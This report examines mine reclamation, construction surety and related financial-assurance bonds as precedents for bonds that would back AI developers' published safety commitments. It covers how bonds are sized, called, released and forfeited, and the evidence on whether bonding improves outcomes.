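# Mine Reclamation, Nuclear Decommissioning and Construction Bonds as Precedents for AI Safety Bonds

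## What a bond guarantees and why one might back an AI safety promise

In some industries, a firm must show before it starts work that there will be money to finish the job, or clean up after it, even if the firm does not pay. This is called financial assurance. The most familiar kind is a bond, which guarantees payment to a named party if the firm fails to meet a named obligation. Such bonds have little in common with the bonds that companies and governments sell to borrow money. American regulators require financial assurance for mines, nuclear power stations, landfills, oil wells and ships carrying oil, among others, and owners of building projects commonly ask their contractors for bonds. An AI safety bond would apply this idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A developer would put money at risk and forfeit it if it broke a safety commitment it had published.

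### Promises that fall due late

A firm that promises to do something expensive later may be unwilling or unable to do it when the time comes. A coal company, for example, must regrade and replant a hillside it has strip-mined after the income from that hillside has stopped. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, a paper for the research institute Resources for the Future, describes how firms usually escape such obligations through bankruptcy, dissolution or abandonment. In bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops creditors from collecting, and environmental claims generally have no priority over other claims. A firm that dissolves can sell or retire its assets gradually, so that nobody is left to sue by the time the damage shows.

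Boyd's figures are old, but they give a sense of the problem's scale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms and found that 37 had estimated obligations larger than their net worth. A federal fund for oil spills had recovered only 19% of its spending from the parties responsible. Bigger fines do little to deter such firms, because a firm that is too insolvent to pay for cleanup can't pay the fines either. Boyd cites a bankruptcy case over filling stations with hundreds of millions of dollars in administrative fines, most of which got no priority.

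AI developers have made similar promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these frameworks. Typically, a company defines a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and commits to tighter security and tighter controls on use once a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Halting is the expensive part, and it would come when the developer has already paid to build the model and customers are waiting for it. All twelve frameworks also include provisions for revising them,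 and some developers have since loosened their commitments.

A mine operator that defaults has often run out of money. A rich AI developer that defaults would more likely have the money to keep its promise but be unwilling to lose sales by doing so. After a large enough catastrophe, though, even a rich developer could be unable to pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes this as an extreme "judgment-proof problem", meaning that those who caused the harm could never pay what a court would order. There would be few parties, if any, left to hold accountable. Trout proposes a mandatory government indemnification programme with fees that rise with risk, not a bond. But the same problem is also a reason for bonding, since the threat of collecting damages afterwards would not deter a developer if there will be nothing to collect.

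### Principal, obligee and surety

The surety bond is the most common bond in American coal mining and the standard one in construction. It has three parties. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* defines the principal as the party that has agreed to fulfil an obligation, the obligee as the party that the bond protects, and the surety as the insurance company that issues the bond. For a coal mine, the principal is the operator and the obligee is the state or federal regulator.

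*Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the operator pays for the bond. The regulator benefits from the bond and pays no premium. Before issuing it, the surety often has the operator sign an indemnity agreement, which Nationwide, an insurer that sells such bonds, describes as a promise to repay the surety if a loss occurs. The operator then files the bond with the regulator and may not disturb the ground until the regulator accepts it. If the operator later restores the land, the regulator releases the bond, and the surety keeps the premiums without having paid a claim.

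If the operator defaults, the regulator calls the bond. Only the regulator can, because the bond is payable to it; a neighbour with a muddy stream has no claim on the money. The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983), the federal rules for coal bonds. The regulator writes to the operator and the surety, gives its reasons and the amount, and tells them how they can still avoid forfeiture. It may let the surety finish the work instead of paying. Otherwise it collects, spends the money on the site, and leaves the surety to recover its loss from the operator under the indemnity agreement. (Confusingly, the coal rules use "indemnity agreement" for the bond itself, which is a promise to the regulator and not to the surety.)

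So the loss is meant to pass from the obligee to the surety, and then back to the principal that caused it. An insurance policy, by contrast, has two parties, and the insurer expects a certain number of claims, pays them and bears the loss. Surety companies write bonds "with the expectation that there will be no losses", according to Merchants Bonding's *Surety Bond Basics*, and the principal retains the economic risk. A surety's premium is therefore more like a fee for using its credit than a contribution towards expected losses.

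That is the theory, as described by companies that sell bonds. But a principal that goes bankrupt may be unable to repay the surety, which is then in the position of a lender with a bad loan. Sureties protect themselves by examining the firm beforehand and asking for collateral. GAO's *Surface Mining* (1988) found that some sureties required collateral of as much as 100% of a coal bond's face value. At that level the operator has in effect handed over the whole sum in advance and pays a premium on top. Boyd counts the examination as a public benefit, because insurers, sureties and banks examine a polluter's finances and environmental risks for their own commercial reasons, and the regulator benefits from their scrutiny.

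### How far the money stands outside the firm

A firm can also give assurance without a surety. Under the coal rules, an operator can post a collateral bond, backed by cash, certificates of deposit, government bonds, highly rated securities, a first claim on real estate, or a bank's letter of credit. It can also post a self-bond, which is its own promise to pay, if it or a corporate guarantor passes a financial test. Several states also run bond pools, in which each operator posts a bond that may be smaller than the cost of restoring its site and usually pays a fee on every ton of coal. If an operator defaults, the shared fund tops up its bond.

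It is useful to rank all of these arrangements by how independent the money is of the firm that owes the work, since that largely determines how much remains if the firm fails. In a 2005 review of environmental cleanups, GAO rated most of these arrangements by the financial risk to the government and the cost to the company, and the table shows its ratings beside the ranking. GAO examined hazardous-waste rules, where the "corporate financial test" is the equivalent of a self-bond, and it did not rate bond pools.

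| Form of assurance | Where the money is | Risk to government | Cost to firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or trust fund | With the regulator or an outside trustee | Low | High |
| Letter of credit | With a bank that must pay on demand | Low | High |
| Surety bond | With a surety that must pay, then seeks repayment | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Bond pool | Partly in a fund that many operators pay into | Not rated | Not rated |
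| Parent guarantee | With a company that owns or controls the firm | High | Low |
| Self-bond | In the firm, if anywhere | High | Low |

The forms that cost firms least expose the government most. Outside money is both safe for the government and expensive for the firm because somebody has set it aside or taken on the risk of paying it. Even a trust fund, at the top of the table, may fall short if the regulator lets the firm pay in over time.

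A bond pool's money is outside any one operator but inside the industry, so a slump in coal can cause defaults and shrink the pool's fee income at the same time. A parent guarantee has a similar flaw, because the money is outside the subsidiary but inside the corporate group. GAO also warned that a "captive" insurer, which a firm owns and uses to insure itself, may be in distress when the firm is.

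The self-bond comes last because the firm sets aside no money with an outsider and provides no outside guarantee. Its protection is the financial test, which GAO pointed out depends on the assumption that a company's recent results predict its future. By the time a company fails the test, it may be unable to afford the outside guarantee that is supposed to replace its promise. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* compared federal rules in 2016 for coal, hard-rock mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that they still allowed self-bonding only for surface coal mining. By then, three of the largest American coal companies, all of which used self-bonds, had filed for bankruptcy.

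### Paying for the work and discouraging default

A bond does two jobs. It pays for the work if the firm defaults, and it gives the firm a reason not to default. The coal rules state both in a provision on alternative systems such as bond pools. Any alternative must leave the regulator with enough money to complete the restoration of every site in default, and it must give the operator "a substantial economic incentive" to comply. (GAO notes that the regulations never define the phrase.)

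Funding restoration and giving the operator a reason to comply are separate functions, and a policy can achieve one without the other. A well-funded bond pool can pay to restore an abandoned site even if the operator had little of its own money at stake. A large fine payable to the treasury might frighten a solvent operator into compliance, but it sets aside no money for restoration.

The right size for the bond, and what happens to the money, depend on which job matters more. Under the coal rules, the regulator sets an amount that would let it complete the reclamation plan itself. If the forfeited money exceeds the cost of the work, the regulator returns the surplus to whoever paid it. If the money falls short, the operator owes the difference. Such a bond does not punish anyone, because it is limited to the cost of completion. Under a penalty bond, by contrast, the firm forfeits the whole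 sum on breach, however much or little the obligee lost.

An AI safety bond would mostly have to be a penalty bond, because no contractor can fulfill a promise such as not releasing a model once the developer has broken it. Some safety commitments do leave work that someone else could price and perform, such as a test that the developer skipped.

A simple example shows how a bond's size and location interact. Suppose finishing a job costs 100, and a firm that abandons the job forfeits its bond. Suppose also that the firm has put its other assets out of reach, so the regulator can collect only the bond.

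If the job costs 100 to finish and the firm has posted a cash bond of 100, it can finish and get the bond back, or default and lose the bond. Both options cost it 100, so anything else it would lose by defaulting, such as its chance of another permit, gives it a reason to finish. If it defaults anyway, the regulator has enough money to finish the job.

If the job costs 100 and the firm has posted a cash bond of 40, the firm saves 60 by walking away. A firm that cares only about money will do so, leaving the regulator with 40 to do the job. The law may still hold the firm liable for the missing 60, as the coal rules do, but the regulator can't collect it from a company with no assets left.

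A self-bond of 100 from a firm that has become insolvent has the same face value as the full cash bond, but the firm cannot afford to finish the work. It loses nothing more by defaulting, because it pledged only its own promise to pay. The regulator joins the other creditors, and if they recover ten cents on the dollar, it gets 10 and is short by 90. GAO describes a similar risk with actual self-bonds, where a state may recover only some of the promised money, or possibly none, and taxpayers could bear the cost.

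One formula covers these cases. Let C be the cost of finishing, B the outside money in the bond (no more than C), and A the value of any other assets the regulator could seize. A firm that walks away loses B + min(A, C − B). If A is at least C, the firm loses C whatever the size of the bond, so a rich firm within reach of the courts has to pay either way. If A is zero, the firm loses only B. A self-bond contains no outside money, so B is zero and the firm loses min(A, C), the same as with no bond.

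Under a surety bond, the surety pays the regulator the bond amount even if the firm is insolvent, so the work gets paid for. The firm must then repay the surety under an indemnity agreement, which an insolvent firm cannot do. Unless the surety took collateral, a failing firm therefore has little to fear from the bond being called. This is tolerable for a mine, where the main aim is to restore the land, but it would be a serious defect in an AI safety bond, whose main purpose would be to change what the developer does.

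The right size for the bond also changes. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model, and releasing it would earn the developer 500. A cash bond of 100 is then too small, however securely the trustee holds it. The bond must exceed the profit from breaking the promise, and the developer knows that profit much better than any regulator does.

### Catastrophe bonds

Some writers have proposed a different instrument for AI, the catastrophe bond, which is a security whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that a developer issue the bond through a separate legal entity, which holds the investors' money as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which the article estimates at 10% to 14% of the sum they put in. If the disaster happens, the collateral funds the payouts.

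The developer in this arrangement is buying protection, much as it would from an insurer, and the bond pays out only if harm occurs, whether or not the developer kept its safety commitments. The proposal does include an incentive for safety, a surcharge on the coupon that would rise or fall with an independent index of the developer's safety practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standard setting, underwriting and auditing, because issuing one already requires a costly assessment of the risk. A safety bond would need some of the same work. Someone would have to establish that the developer had broken its commitment before the bond could be called, though nobody would have to estimate the odds of a disaster.

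## Construction performance bonds: a guarantor that checks the firm and finishes the work

Before a contractor starts on a large public building in the United States, a surety has normally examined the contractor's accounts and past projects and guaranteed the job. If the contractor defaults, the surety can pay the owner or hire another builder to finish the work. Courts have spent decades working out when the surety must do either, because contractors often do poor or late work without defaulting.

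### Why American public works carry bonds

The Miller Act of 1935 requires builders to give the federal government two bonds before they can receive a contract. The performance bond protects the government if the builder fails to do the work, and the payment bond protects subcontractors and suppliers if the builder fails to pay them. The Act now forms sections 3131 to 3134 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, beginning with *Bonds of contractors of public buildings or works* (2022).

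The payment bond exists because creditors can't claim government property. On a private job, an unpaid supplier can file a lien, a legal claim on the building itself. An industry coalition pointed out in the trade magazine Concrete Products (2021) that nobody can file one on a federal courthouse. The Miller Act's predecessor, the Heard Act, required a single bond to cover both finishing the work and paying suppliers. That bond might not hold enough money for everyone when a job failed, according to *Little Miller Act States*, an account of these laws by the bond agency National Surety.

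The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-1 General* (2026) requires both bonds on federal construction contracts above $150,000. On contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, the contractor only has to protect its subcontractors and suppliers, and can use alternatives such as a letter of credit or an escrow account if the contracting officer offers them. The Federal Register (2023) records only one increase in the threshold for requiring both bonds, from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2010. Congress has since exempted that threshold from the inflation adjustments that apply to other purchasing thresholds, and the government left it out of the October 2025 adjustments (Federal Register, 2025). As prices rise, the requirement applies to smaller jobs.

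Each bond must cover the full contract price, according to Cohen Seglias' *Miller Act*, a law firm's guide. Canadian bonds typically each cover half the price, according to *Surety Bonding in Canada* (2025), a report by the Canadian Centre for Economic Analysis. The U.S. Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts, has held that the bonding clause is part of a federal construction contract by law, even if the government left it out.

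### What a surety checks, and how much it will guarantee

A surety writes bonds expecting no losses, so it has to choose contractors carefully. According to CANCEA, it examines each contractor's experience, record of managing money and projects, capacity to do the work, and character. If the contractor looks too risky, the surety refuses to issue the bond, whereas a car insurer might raise the price.

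Premiums are commonly between 0.5% and 3% of the contract price. No regulator sets them, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The contractor passes the cost on to the owner in its bid. Some owners ask for a bond worth less than the full contract to save money, but the National Academies report that this has no measurable benefit because underwriters assess every bond as though they could lose the whole contract price.

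The surety also limits how much bonded work a contractor can have in hand, usually with one ceiling for any single job and another for all the contractor's unfinished bonded jobs together. A firm with ceilings of $10 million per job and $30 million in total, and $24 million of bonded work still to do, could get a bond for a $6 million job but not for an $8 million one. These limits restrain contractors that would otherwise take on more than they can manage, and give them a reason to care about their standing with the surety long after a particular bond has expired.

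The Treasury Department's Circular 570 lists the companies whose bonds federal agencies may accept, and limits any single bond from a company to 10% of that company's capital and surplus. A company that wants to write a larger bond must share the excess with other sureties or reinsure it. This still leaves the largest sureties plenty of room. Liberty Mutual (2023) puts the combined Treasury limit of its companies at $2.6 billion. But the limit applies to each bond separately, so a surety can still write many bonds for a single industry, which became a problem in coal.

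### From a complaint to a default

The American Institute of Architects' *Document A312* (2010) is a standard form that sets out what happens when a job goes wrong. It is among the most widely used performance bonds in private construction, according to JD Supra's *Risk is more than just a board game*. Federal agencies use their own form.

The owner begins by notifying the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default. Either the owner or the surety can then ask for a meeting of all three, which must normally take place within ten business days of the surety receiving the notice. The contractor may get more time if everyone agrees. If the meeting fails to solve the problem, the owner declares a default, terminates the contract and notifies the surety. The owner must also agree to put the unpaid part of the contract price towards finishing the job.

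The surety then has to act promptly, but it chooses how. If the owner consents, the surety can keep the original contractor on the job, usually by lending it money. It can take over the work itself through agents or other contractors. It can find a replacement contractor, have that firm supply new bonds, and pay the owner the extra cost. It can investigate what it owes and pay that sum. Or it can deny liability and give its reasons. The bond's face value caps what the surety can lose under every option except a takeover.

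Suppose a school district agrees to pay $10 million for a new school, and the contractor quits after receiving $6 million. The district still has $4 million. If a replacement contractor charges $5.5 million to finish, the surety owes the missing $1.5 million, plus certain legal, design and delay costs. A bond for the full $10 million leaves a large margin. A coal regulator never owed the mine operator anything, so it has no unpaid balance to draw on, and the bond may be its only money for reclamation.

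The owner can lose this protection by being vague. In *L & A Contracting Co. v. S. Concrete Servs., Inc.* (1994), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a bridge project in Apalachicola, Florida. L & A, the general contractor, had hired Southern Concrete to supply concrete, and a surety, Fidelity & Deposit, had guaranteed Southern's performance. Southern delivered slowly, and some of the concrete was poor. In May 1987 L & A wrote to Southern that it had breached the contract and had five days to fix the problems, and sent the surety a copy. Southern's performance improved for a while. When the surety made a routine inquiry in August, L & A replied that Southern was performing satisfactorily.

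By January 1988 L & A was complaining again, and it asked the surety in writing to "take the necessary steps to fulfill this contract". The surety did nothing. Southern finished the job in May, and L & A never refused Southern's deliveries. The trial court ordered Southern and the surety to pay $642,269. The appeals court upheld the judgment against Southern but reversed the one against the surety, because L & A had never declared a default and none of its letters contained the word "default".

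L & A had cited a dictionary to argue that any message making Southern's failures clear was a declaration of default. The Fifth Circuit replied that a breach is a default only if it is serious enough to justify ending the contract, and that the owner (or here the general contractor) must then declare the default in "clear, direct, and unequivocal language". The court's reasoning is fairly persuasive, because a surety needs to know whether there has been a default. The contractor may sue it for interfering in its business if it steps in before one, and it breaks its own promise if it stays out afterward.

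Wright, Constable & Skeen's *Surety Case Law Note* reports that later courts have applied the same test, under which an owner's complaints are not enough. The National Law Review reports that many courts release the surety entirely if the owner does not strictly follow the steps on the A312 form, and that this happened in 2022 to a Massachusetts general contractor claiming on a window supplier's bond. Under the 2010 version of the form, if the owner omits the initial warning, the surety is released only to the extent that it can prove the omission harmed it. Veal (2023), in *AIA A312 Performance Bond*, calls this the form's one major shift of risk. The owner must still declare the default and terminate the contract.

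### Do bonded projects turn out better?

The most widely quoted figures come from the industry that sells the bonds. Its trade association, the Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA), commissioned EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025) and first released the findings in 2022. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed owners and developers, interviewed experts on construction defaults, and modelled portfolios of bonded and unbonded projects. The survey had 100 responses, according to an SFAA fact sheet (2023).

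EY reported that finishing a project after a default cost 85% more and took nearly twice as long without a bond. Three-quarters of the owners and developers thought bonding lowered contractors' prices. These results come largely from asking people about their experience, and nobody followed matched projects from start to finish. Owners who regularly pay for bonds may also be inclined to favor them.

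EY assumed, rather than measured, how much more often unbonded projects default than bonded ones, and calculated results for rates 2.5, 5 and 10 times as high. For the highest figure, it cited a 2017 Canadian study, CANCEA's *The Economic Value of Surety Bonding in Canada*. That study reviewed more than 150,000 bonded projects and more than 3,000 contractor defaults, and reported that an unbonded construction firm was ten times as likely to become insolvent as a bonded one. A firm's insolvency is different from a default on a contract, since a solvent firm can default on a job and an insolvent one can default on several.

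Later accounts dropped the figure's qualifications. *Canadian study reaffirms the economic and social value of surety bonds*, published by NASBP, an association of bond agents, replaced "insolvent" with "default". In Construction Business Owner's *How surety bonds can better your business*, an SFAA vice president said that unbonded projects default 2.5 to 10 times more often, as though this were EY's finding. SFAA has also cited the EY study in a letter to Congress. It has an obvious interest in the answer, since its members write 98% of American surety and fidelity bonds, according to the same letter.

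The newer Canadian report has a similar funder, the Surety Association of Canada, although CANCEA says it alone determined the methods and content. CANCEA put confidential data from seven sureties into a simulation of the Canadian economy. It estimated that bonds on public infrastructure protect $3.85 of GDP for every dollar of premium, or $27.24 if insolvencies rise to five times their current level, so the result depends heavily on the assumed insolvency rate. At current rates, the same model estimates that bonds protect only 43 cents of government tax revenue per dollar of premium, so the case for bonding rests mostly on benefits to people outside government.

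Comparisons of bonded and unbonded firms are also hard to interpret because sureties choose whom to bond. Suppose 100 contractors want work and ten will fail. The sureties refuse 20 firms, including eight of those ten. Two of the 80 bonded firms fail (2.5%), and so do eight of the 20 unbonded ones (40%). Unbonded firms are 16 times as likely to fail, even though the bond has not changed how any firm works or how many fail in total. An owner that requires a bond still benefits, because it avoids most of the firms that will fail, but if those firms find work elsewhere, other owners bear the failures.

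EY acknowledges in a footnote that riskier private projects may have more trouble getting bonds, and that its analysis does not reflect this. Its survey also suggests that some of the gap could come from screening. On bonded projects, 96% of respondents said that someone had checked the contractor in advance, compared with 61% on unbonded ones. An owner could do some of that checking without buying a bond.

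Bonds also seem to change how contractors behave. By nearly five to one, EY's respondents were more likely to say that a contractor in financial trouble puts bonded jobs ahead of unbonded ones than to say the reverse. This is what one would expect if the contractor has promised to repay the surety. But other jobs can suffer, because a struggling firm that moves its crew to a bonded site takes it from somewhere else.

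Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) provide better evidence in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, which studies US government contracts from 2005 to 2015. The federal threshold for requiring bonds on construction work changed during that period, altering which contracts needed a bond for reasons unrelated to any particular builder's merits. This removes much of the problem of comparing projects whose owners chose bonds with projects whose owners didn't.

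They found that bonding improved outcomes by 10.5% for delays and 3.7% for extra costs. They estimated that, after premiums, bonding saves about 4% of the federal construction budget, and 16% for mid-size projects. They describe their evidence on the cause as suggestive, and it points to sureties both selecting better contractors and monitoring them during the work. *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018), an earlier paper, framed the comparison as one between officials' bureaucratic checks and oversight by private companies with their own money at stake.

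These improvements are worthwhile but far smaller than a tenfold difference in defaults would suggest. However, they are reductions in delays and overruns, so they don't show how many defaults bonding prevents. The findings also apply mainly to contracts near the $150,000 threshold, which are small by federal standards, and the effect on a billion-dollar bridge could be quite different.

Surety bonding has at least been profitable. In *Economy and Infrastructure Buildout Likely to Steer Surety Market*, AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, put the surety market's total net profit at $2.5 billion for 2021, up more than $400 million from 2020, when the pandemic hurt results. Sureties evidently avoid most of the losses they guarantee against. These profits are consistent with careful screening, but overcharging could also produce them.

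### Slow sureties and excluded contractors

An owner with a half-built school wants work to resume quickly, but may have to wait while the surety investigates whether it owes anything. If the owner hires a replacement contractor in the meantime, it can lose the bond's protection entirely. Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Depriving a Performance Bond Surety of Completion Options* reports that Florida courts have consistently held that hiring a replacement without first giving the surety notice and a chance to choose among its options is a material breach of the bond.

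The AIA form gives the owner some leverage. If the surety does not act with reasonable promptness, the owner can send another written notice, and seven days after receiving it the surety is itself in default. A surety that chooses to complete the work is also liable for delay costs caused by its own actions or inaction. But the parties can dispute what "reasonable promptness" means, and if the surety denies the claim, the owner has to sue.

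A letter of credit would be faster than a bond because the bank pays on demand. The Arizona Department of Transportation (2019) offers a brochure that makes the case for bonds instead: a letter of credit does not assure the owner that the contractor is competent, and a surety takes on the risk of completing the project. Both points seem right. The owner has to decide whether it mainly wants money quickly or a finished building. If it wants the building, it has to accept the surety's right to investigate before paying.

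The other common complaint is that bonds keep small firms out. A young company has little of the track record that a surety wants to see, and it may need several bonds to compete for public work. One of these is a bid bond, which guarantees that a winning bidder will sign the contract and provide the other bonds (House Small Business Committee, 2022). The complaint led Washington State's transport department to survey contractors in 2022 about bonding and other requirements (WSDOT, 2023). The concern is particularly strong for firms owned by women and members of minorities, and many government programmes have relaxed bonding rules for them. *Playing it safe or playing favorites*, an article in the American University Law Review, notes that after decades of debate neither supporters nor opponents have produced much empirical evidence.

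One response is to subsidise the guarantee. The Small Business Administration covers part of a surety's losses on small contractors' bonds. After cutting the programme's fees, it hired 2M Research (2020) to find out whether the cuts had affected how many firms and sureties took part. Such a programme gets more small firms into bonded work, but it moves some of the risk back to the taxpayers the bond was supposed to protect. It also gives sureties less reason to screen firms carefully, because they have less to lose.

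Raising the threshold would spare small contractors the cost of a bond on small jobs. Sureties and their allies reply that many of the subcontractors and suppliers on those jobs are also small businesses, which would lose the protection of the payment bond. SFAA's president warned in Concrete Products that a higher threshold would leave thousands of federal projects without this protection. He was defending his members' sales, but small firms that must buy bonds do have interests that conflict with those of small firms that rely on them.

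### What the surety can see and replace

Construction bonds work well partly because the promise is detailed. The AIA form incorporates the whole construction contract, including all its documents and later changes, and defines a default as an uncorrected failure to comply with a material term. Engineers can visit the site and compare the work with the drawings. They will seldom disagree about whether a major part such as the roof has been built, though they may disagree about whether a crack matters.

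Even so, some defaults are much easier to establish than others. New Jersey's guidance on declaring defaults distinguishes contractors that abandon a project because they are insolvent from those that persistently fail to follow the contract. Contractors and sureties usually don't contest a default caused by insolvency, because the work has visibly stopped. A bankruptcy filing alone does not establish a default, since a bankrupt firm may still be building. Southern Concrete's slow deliveries in Apalachicola were a harder case because the firm kept working and the other side kept accepting the work.

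The surety also needs other contractors who can do the job. Other builders can read the same drawings and bid to finish the school, and their bids establish what the default has cost. More than 90% of the default experts EY consulted thought that owners generally lack the expertise and resources to complete a failed project themselves, and that sureties have both. Without replacement contractors, much of that expertise would be useless. If the original firm would not or could not perform, the surety could only pay or refuse to pay. A surety that guaranteed a developer's promise not to release an AI model would have the same two options.

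## Coal reclamation bonds: how they are set, released and forfeited

Another contractor can restore a strip mine, just as another builder can finish a school. The harder problem for a coal regulator is deciding how large the bond should be, because it must do so before mining starts, using the operator's plan, and may not need the money for decades.

### The mines that prompted the law

According to GAO's 2018 report, Congress had found by 1977 that coal mining had disturbed a great deal of land that companies had done little or nothing to restore, harming nearby residents and the environment.

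The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act, which Congress passed that year, set up a fund to restore land that mines had abandoned before the Act, financed partly by a fee on coal production. The Act also created the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), part of the Department of the Interior. According to OSMRE's *Status of the Abandoned Mine Land Fund*, the fund had taken in about $14.2 billion by September 2025, including $3.8 billion in interest. By 2017 the programme had spent about $3.9 billion on restoration, and at least $10.2 billion of work remained. Later coal companies are therefore paying to clean up after earlier ones, and bonds are supposed to prevent the same problem at newer mines.

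An operator needs a permit to open a new mine. The application must include a reclamation plan that describes how much the operator will mine and how and when it will restore the land. The operator must also post a bond before disturbing the ground. These rules cover strip mines and the surface effects of underground mines.

The reclamation plan has to meet detailed standards. The operator must generally return the land to roughly its original shape, which means removing the heaps of waste rock and the cliffs left where it cut into a hillside. Water leaving the site must meet federal and state standards. If a West Virginia site is to become forest, the operator must plant at least 500 woody plants per acre and at least five species of tree, three of them valuable hardwoods such as oak or maple. Stricter standards require larger bonds, because the bond has to cover the cost of meeting them.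 The standards also give inspectors something definite to check, since two inspectors who count the trees on an acre should get about the same number.

### State regulators and their federal overseer

A state can run its own coal programme, an arrangement called primacy, if the Secretary of the Interior finds that the state has suitable laws, staff and funding. In 2017, 24 states had primacy, while OSMRE directly regulated mines in Tennessee and Washington and on the lands of four tribes. States and tribes are responsible for nearly all permitted sites, according to the Department of the Interior (2026).

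The regulator must inspect each active mine about once a month and do a complete inspection every quarter. OSMRE also inspects a sample of mines in primacy states, and made 1,388 such inspections in the year to June 2016. If OSMRE has reason to believe a mine is breaking the rules, it sends the state a "ten-day notice", which gives the state ten days to respond. In 2015 one of these notices led Pennsylvania to order an operator to post a bond for a water treatment system that had none. If a state's whole programme is deficient and the state won't fix it, OSMRE can start to withdraw its approval of the programme.

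OSMRE evaluates every state programme each year, but GAO pointed out in 2018 that its instructions for these evaluations don't tell staff to check how the state calculates bonds. A state could therefore pass many annual evaluations while its bonds were too small.

### Pricing the work

The bond should equal what it would cost the regulator to carry out the reclamation plan. This is usually more than it would cost the operator, which already has bulldozers and drivers at the mine. Suppose the operator could restore a site for $8 million. A contractor hired by the state might charge $9.5 million for the same work, plus $500,000 to bring in its equipment. The bond should then be $10 million, and a regulator that based it on the operator's costs would be $2 million short.

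Estimates go out of date, so regulators review them. Most regulators GAO interviewed reviewed them at least every two and a half years, halfway through a typical five-year permit. Wyoming reviews its bonds annually, while Pennsylvania may wait the full five years. The regulator must also adjust the bond if the area needing coverage changes.

The adjustment can raise or lower the bond. In 2017 Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become much cheaper and the mine could share reclamation equipment with a neighbouring one. Neither saving is certain to last, because fuel prices can rise again and a slump in coal could close both mines, leaving no neighbour to share equipment with.

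Raising a bond is harder, because the operator has to find more money or persuade a surety to guarantee more. On Navajo land, where OSMRE is the regulator, a review found that one mine's bond was $5.7 million too small. Inflation caused part of the shortfall. The rest included the cost of bringing in equipment, which the operator had left out of its estimate without OSMRE noticing. The operator provided the extra money, which was less than 1% of the $644 million in coal bonds held for Navajo land in 2017.

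Utah failed to get a smaller bond increase from an operator that had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014 the state recalculated the cost of restoring the site and asked for about $195,000 on top of the existing $445,000 bond, but by then it had little chance of getting the money. The operator never provided it, and in 2017 the state collected the $445,000. A Utah official expected that sum to cover the work, so the 2014 estimate may have been too high.

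Earlier reviews would help, but regulators would still face a dilemma when an operator is struggling. OSMRE officials told GAO that it may be difficult to make such an operator pay more without putting it out of business. Insisting on a larger bond may cause the default that the regulator fears, but waiting leaves the bond too small, and the operator may fail anyway. A regulator can avoid this choice only by requiring a large enough bond while the operator can still afford it.

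### Getting the bond back

The regulator returns the bond in three stages. Under the federal coal rules, it can release 60% of the bond for an area once the operator has filled in and regraded the land and controlled its drainage. The second release comes when plants are established. The rules set no percentage for it, but the regulator has to keep enough to pay someone else to replant the area if the plants fail. It releases the rest when the operator has met all the requirements and shown that the plants have succeeded for five years, or ten years in places with 26 inches of rain or less a year.

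For a $10 million bond, the operator would get $6 million back after the regrading. If replanting would cost $1 million, the regulator could return another $3 million once the plants were established, and would keep the last $1 million for the rest of the five or ten years. This gives the operator a much stronger reason to do the earthmoving, which is usually the expensive part, than to finish the reclamation.

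Stacy Page, a former Wyoming mining regulator, said in The Sheridan Press' *Report shows slow rate of coal mine reclamation* that the last stage of reclamation is very expensive for most mines, so many have little motivation to complete it. Page belongs to the Powder River Basin Resource Council, which has campaigned for stricter bonding. The council's 2018 report found that Wyoming's coal mines had reclaimed about 2.4% of the roughly 206 square miles they occupied. This figure overstates the operators' delay, because they were still mining some of that land and couldn't reclaim it until they finished.

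Nationally, operators have completed reclamation and received final release on about 3.1 million acres of coal land, more than the 2.5 million acres now under permit. These figures come from the National Mining Association's *U.S. Mining Reclamation* (2025), which uses OSMRE data.

Final release ends the regulator's hold over the operator's money, even if the land later has problems. GAO's *Surface Coal Mining* (2010) found that no agency had to monitor Appalachian mines that had dumped mountaintop rock into valleys for long-term damage once it had released their bonds. Agencies had run or paid for some studies near reclaimed mines, which found contaminated streams, harm to aquatic life and land that operators had not returned to its original shape. The government can still use pollution laws against such damage, but only in limited circumstances, and the agencies told GAO that they had rarely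 or never needed to.

### Bond pools in practice

In 2017, six states had a bond pool or a similar alternative system: Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia. Under a typical pool, the operator's own bond is a set amount per acre, which may vary with the site and the operator's compliance record.

Suppose an operator posts $3,000 an acre for a 300-acre mine, or $900,000, and restoring the mine would cost $2.5 million. If the operator defaults, the pool must cover the remaining $1.6 million. Suppose the pool has 40 members, each of which mines a million tons of coal a year and pays a fee of ten cents a ton. The pool collects $4 million a year, enough to cover two such defaults. Ten defaults in one year would cost it $16 million while its fee income was falling.

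Idle mines also burden the pool, because they pay no per-ton fee but the pool may still have to help restore them if their operators fail. When a state has fewer working mines, each must pay more to support the idle ones.

States rely on pools to very different degrees. In 2010, West Virginia relied entirely on a pool, Kentucky and Virginia combined a pool with full-cost bonds, and Tennessee used only full-cost bonds. Maryland's arrangement is the most cautious of the six, since its operators post a bond for the full estimated cost and the pool pays only if the bond falls short.

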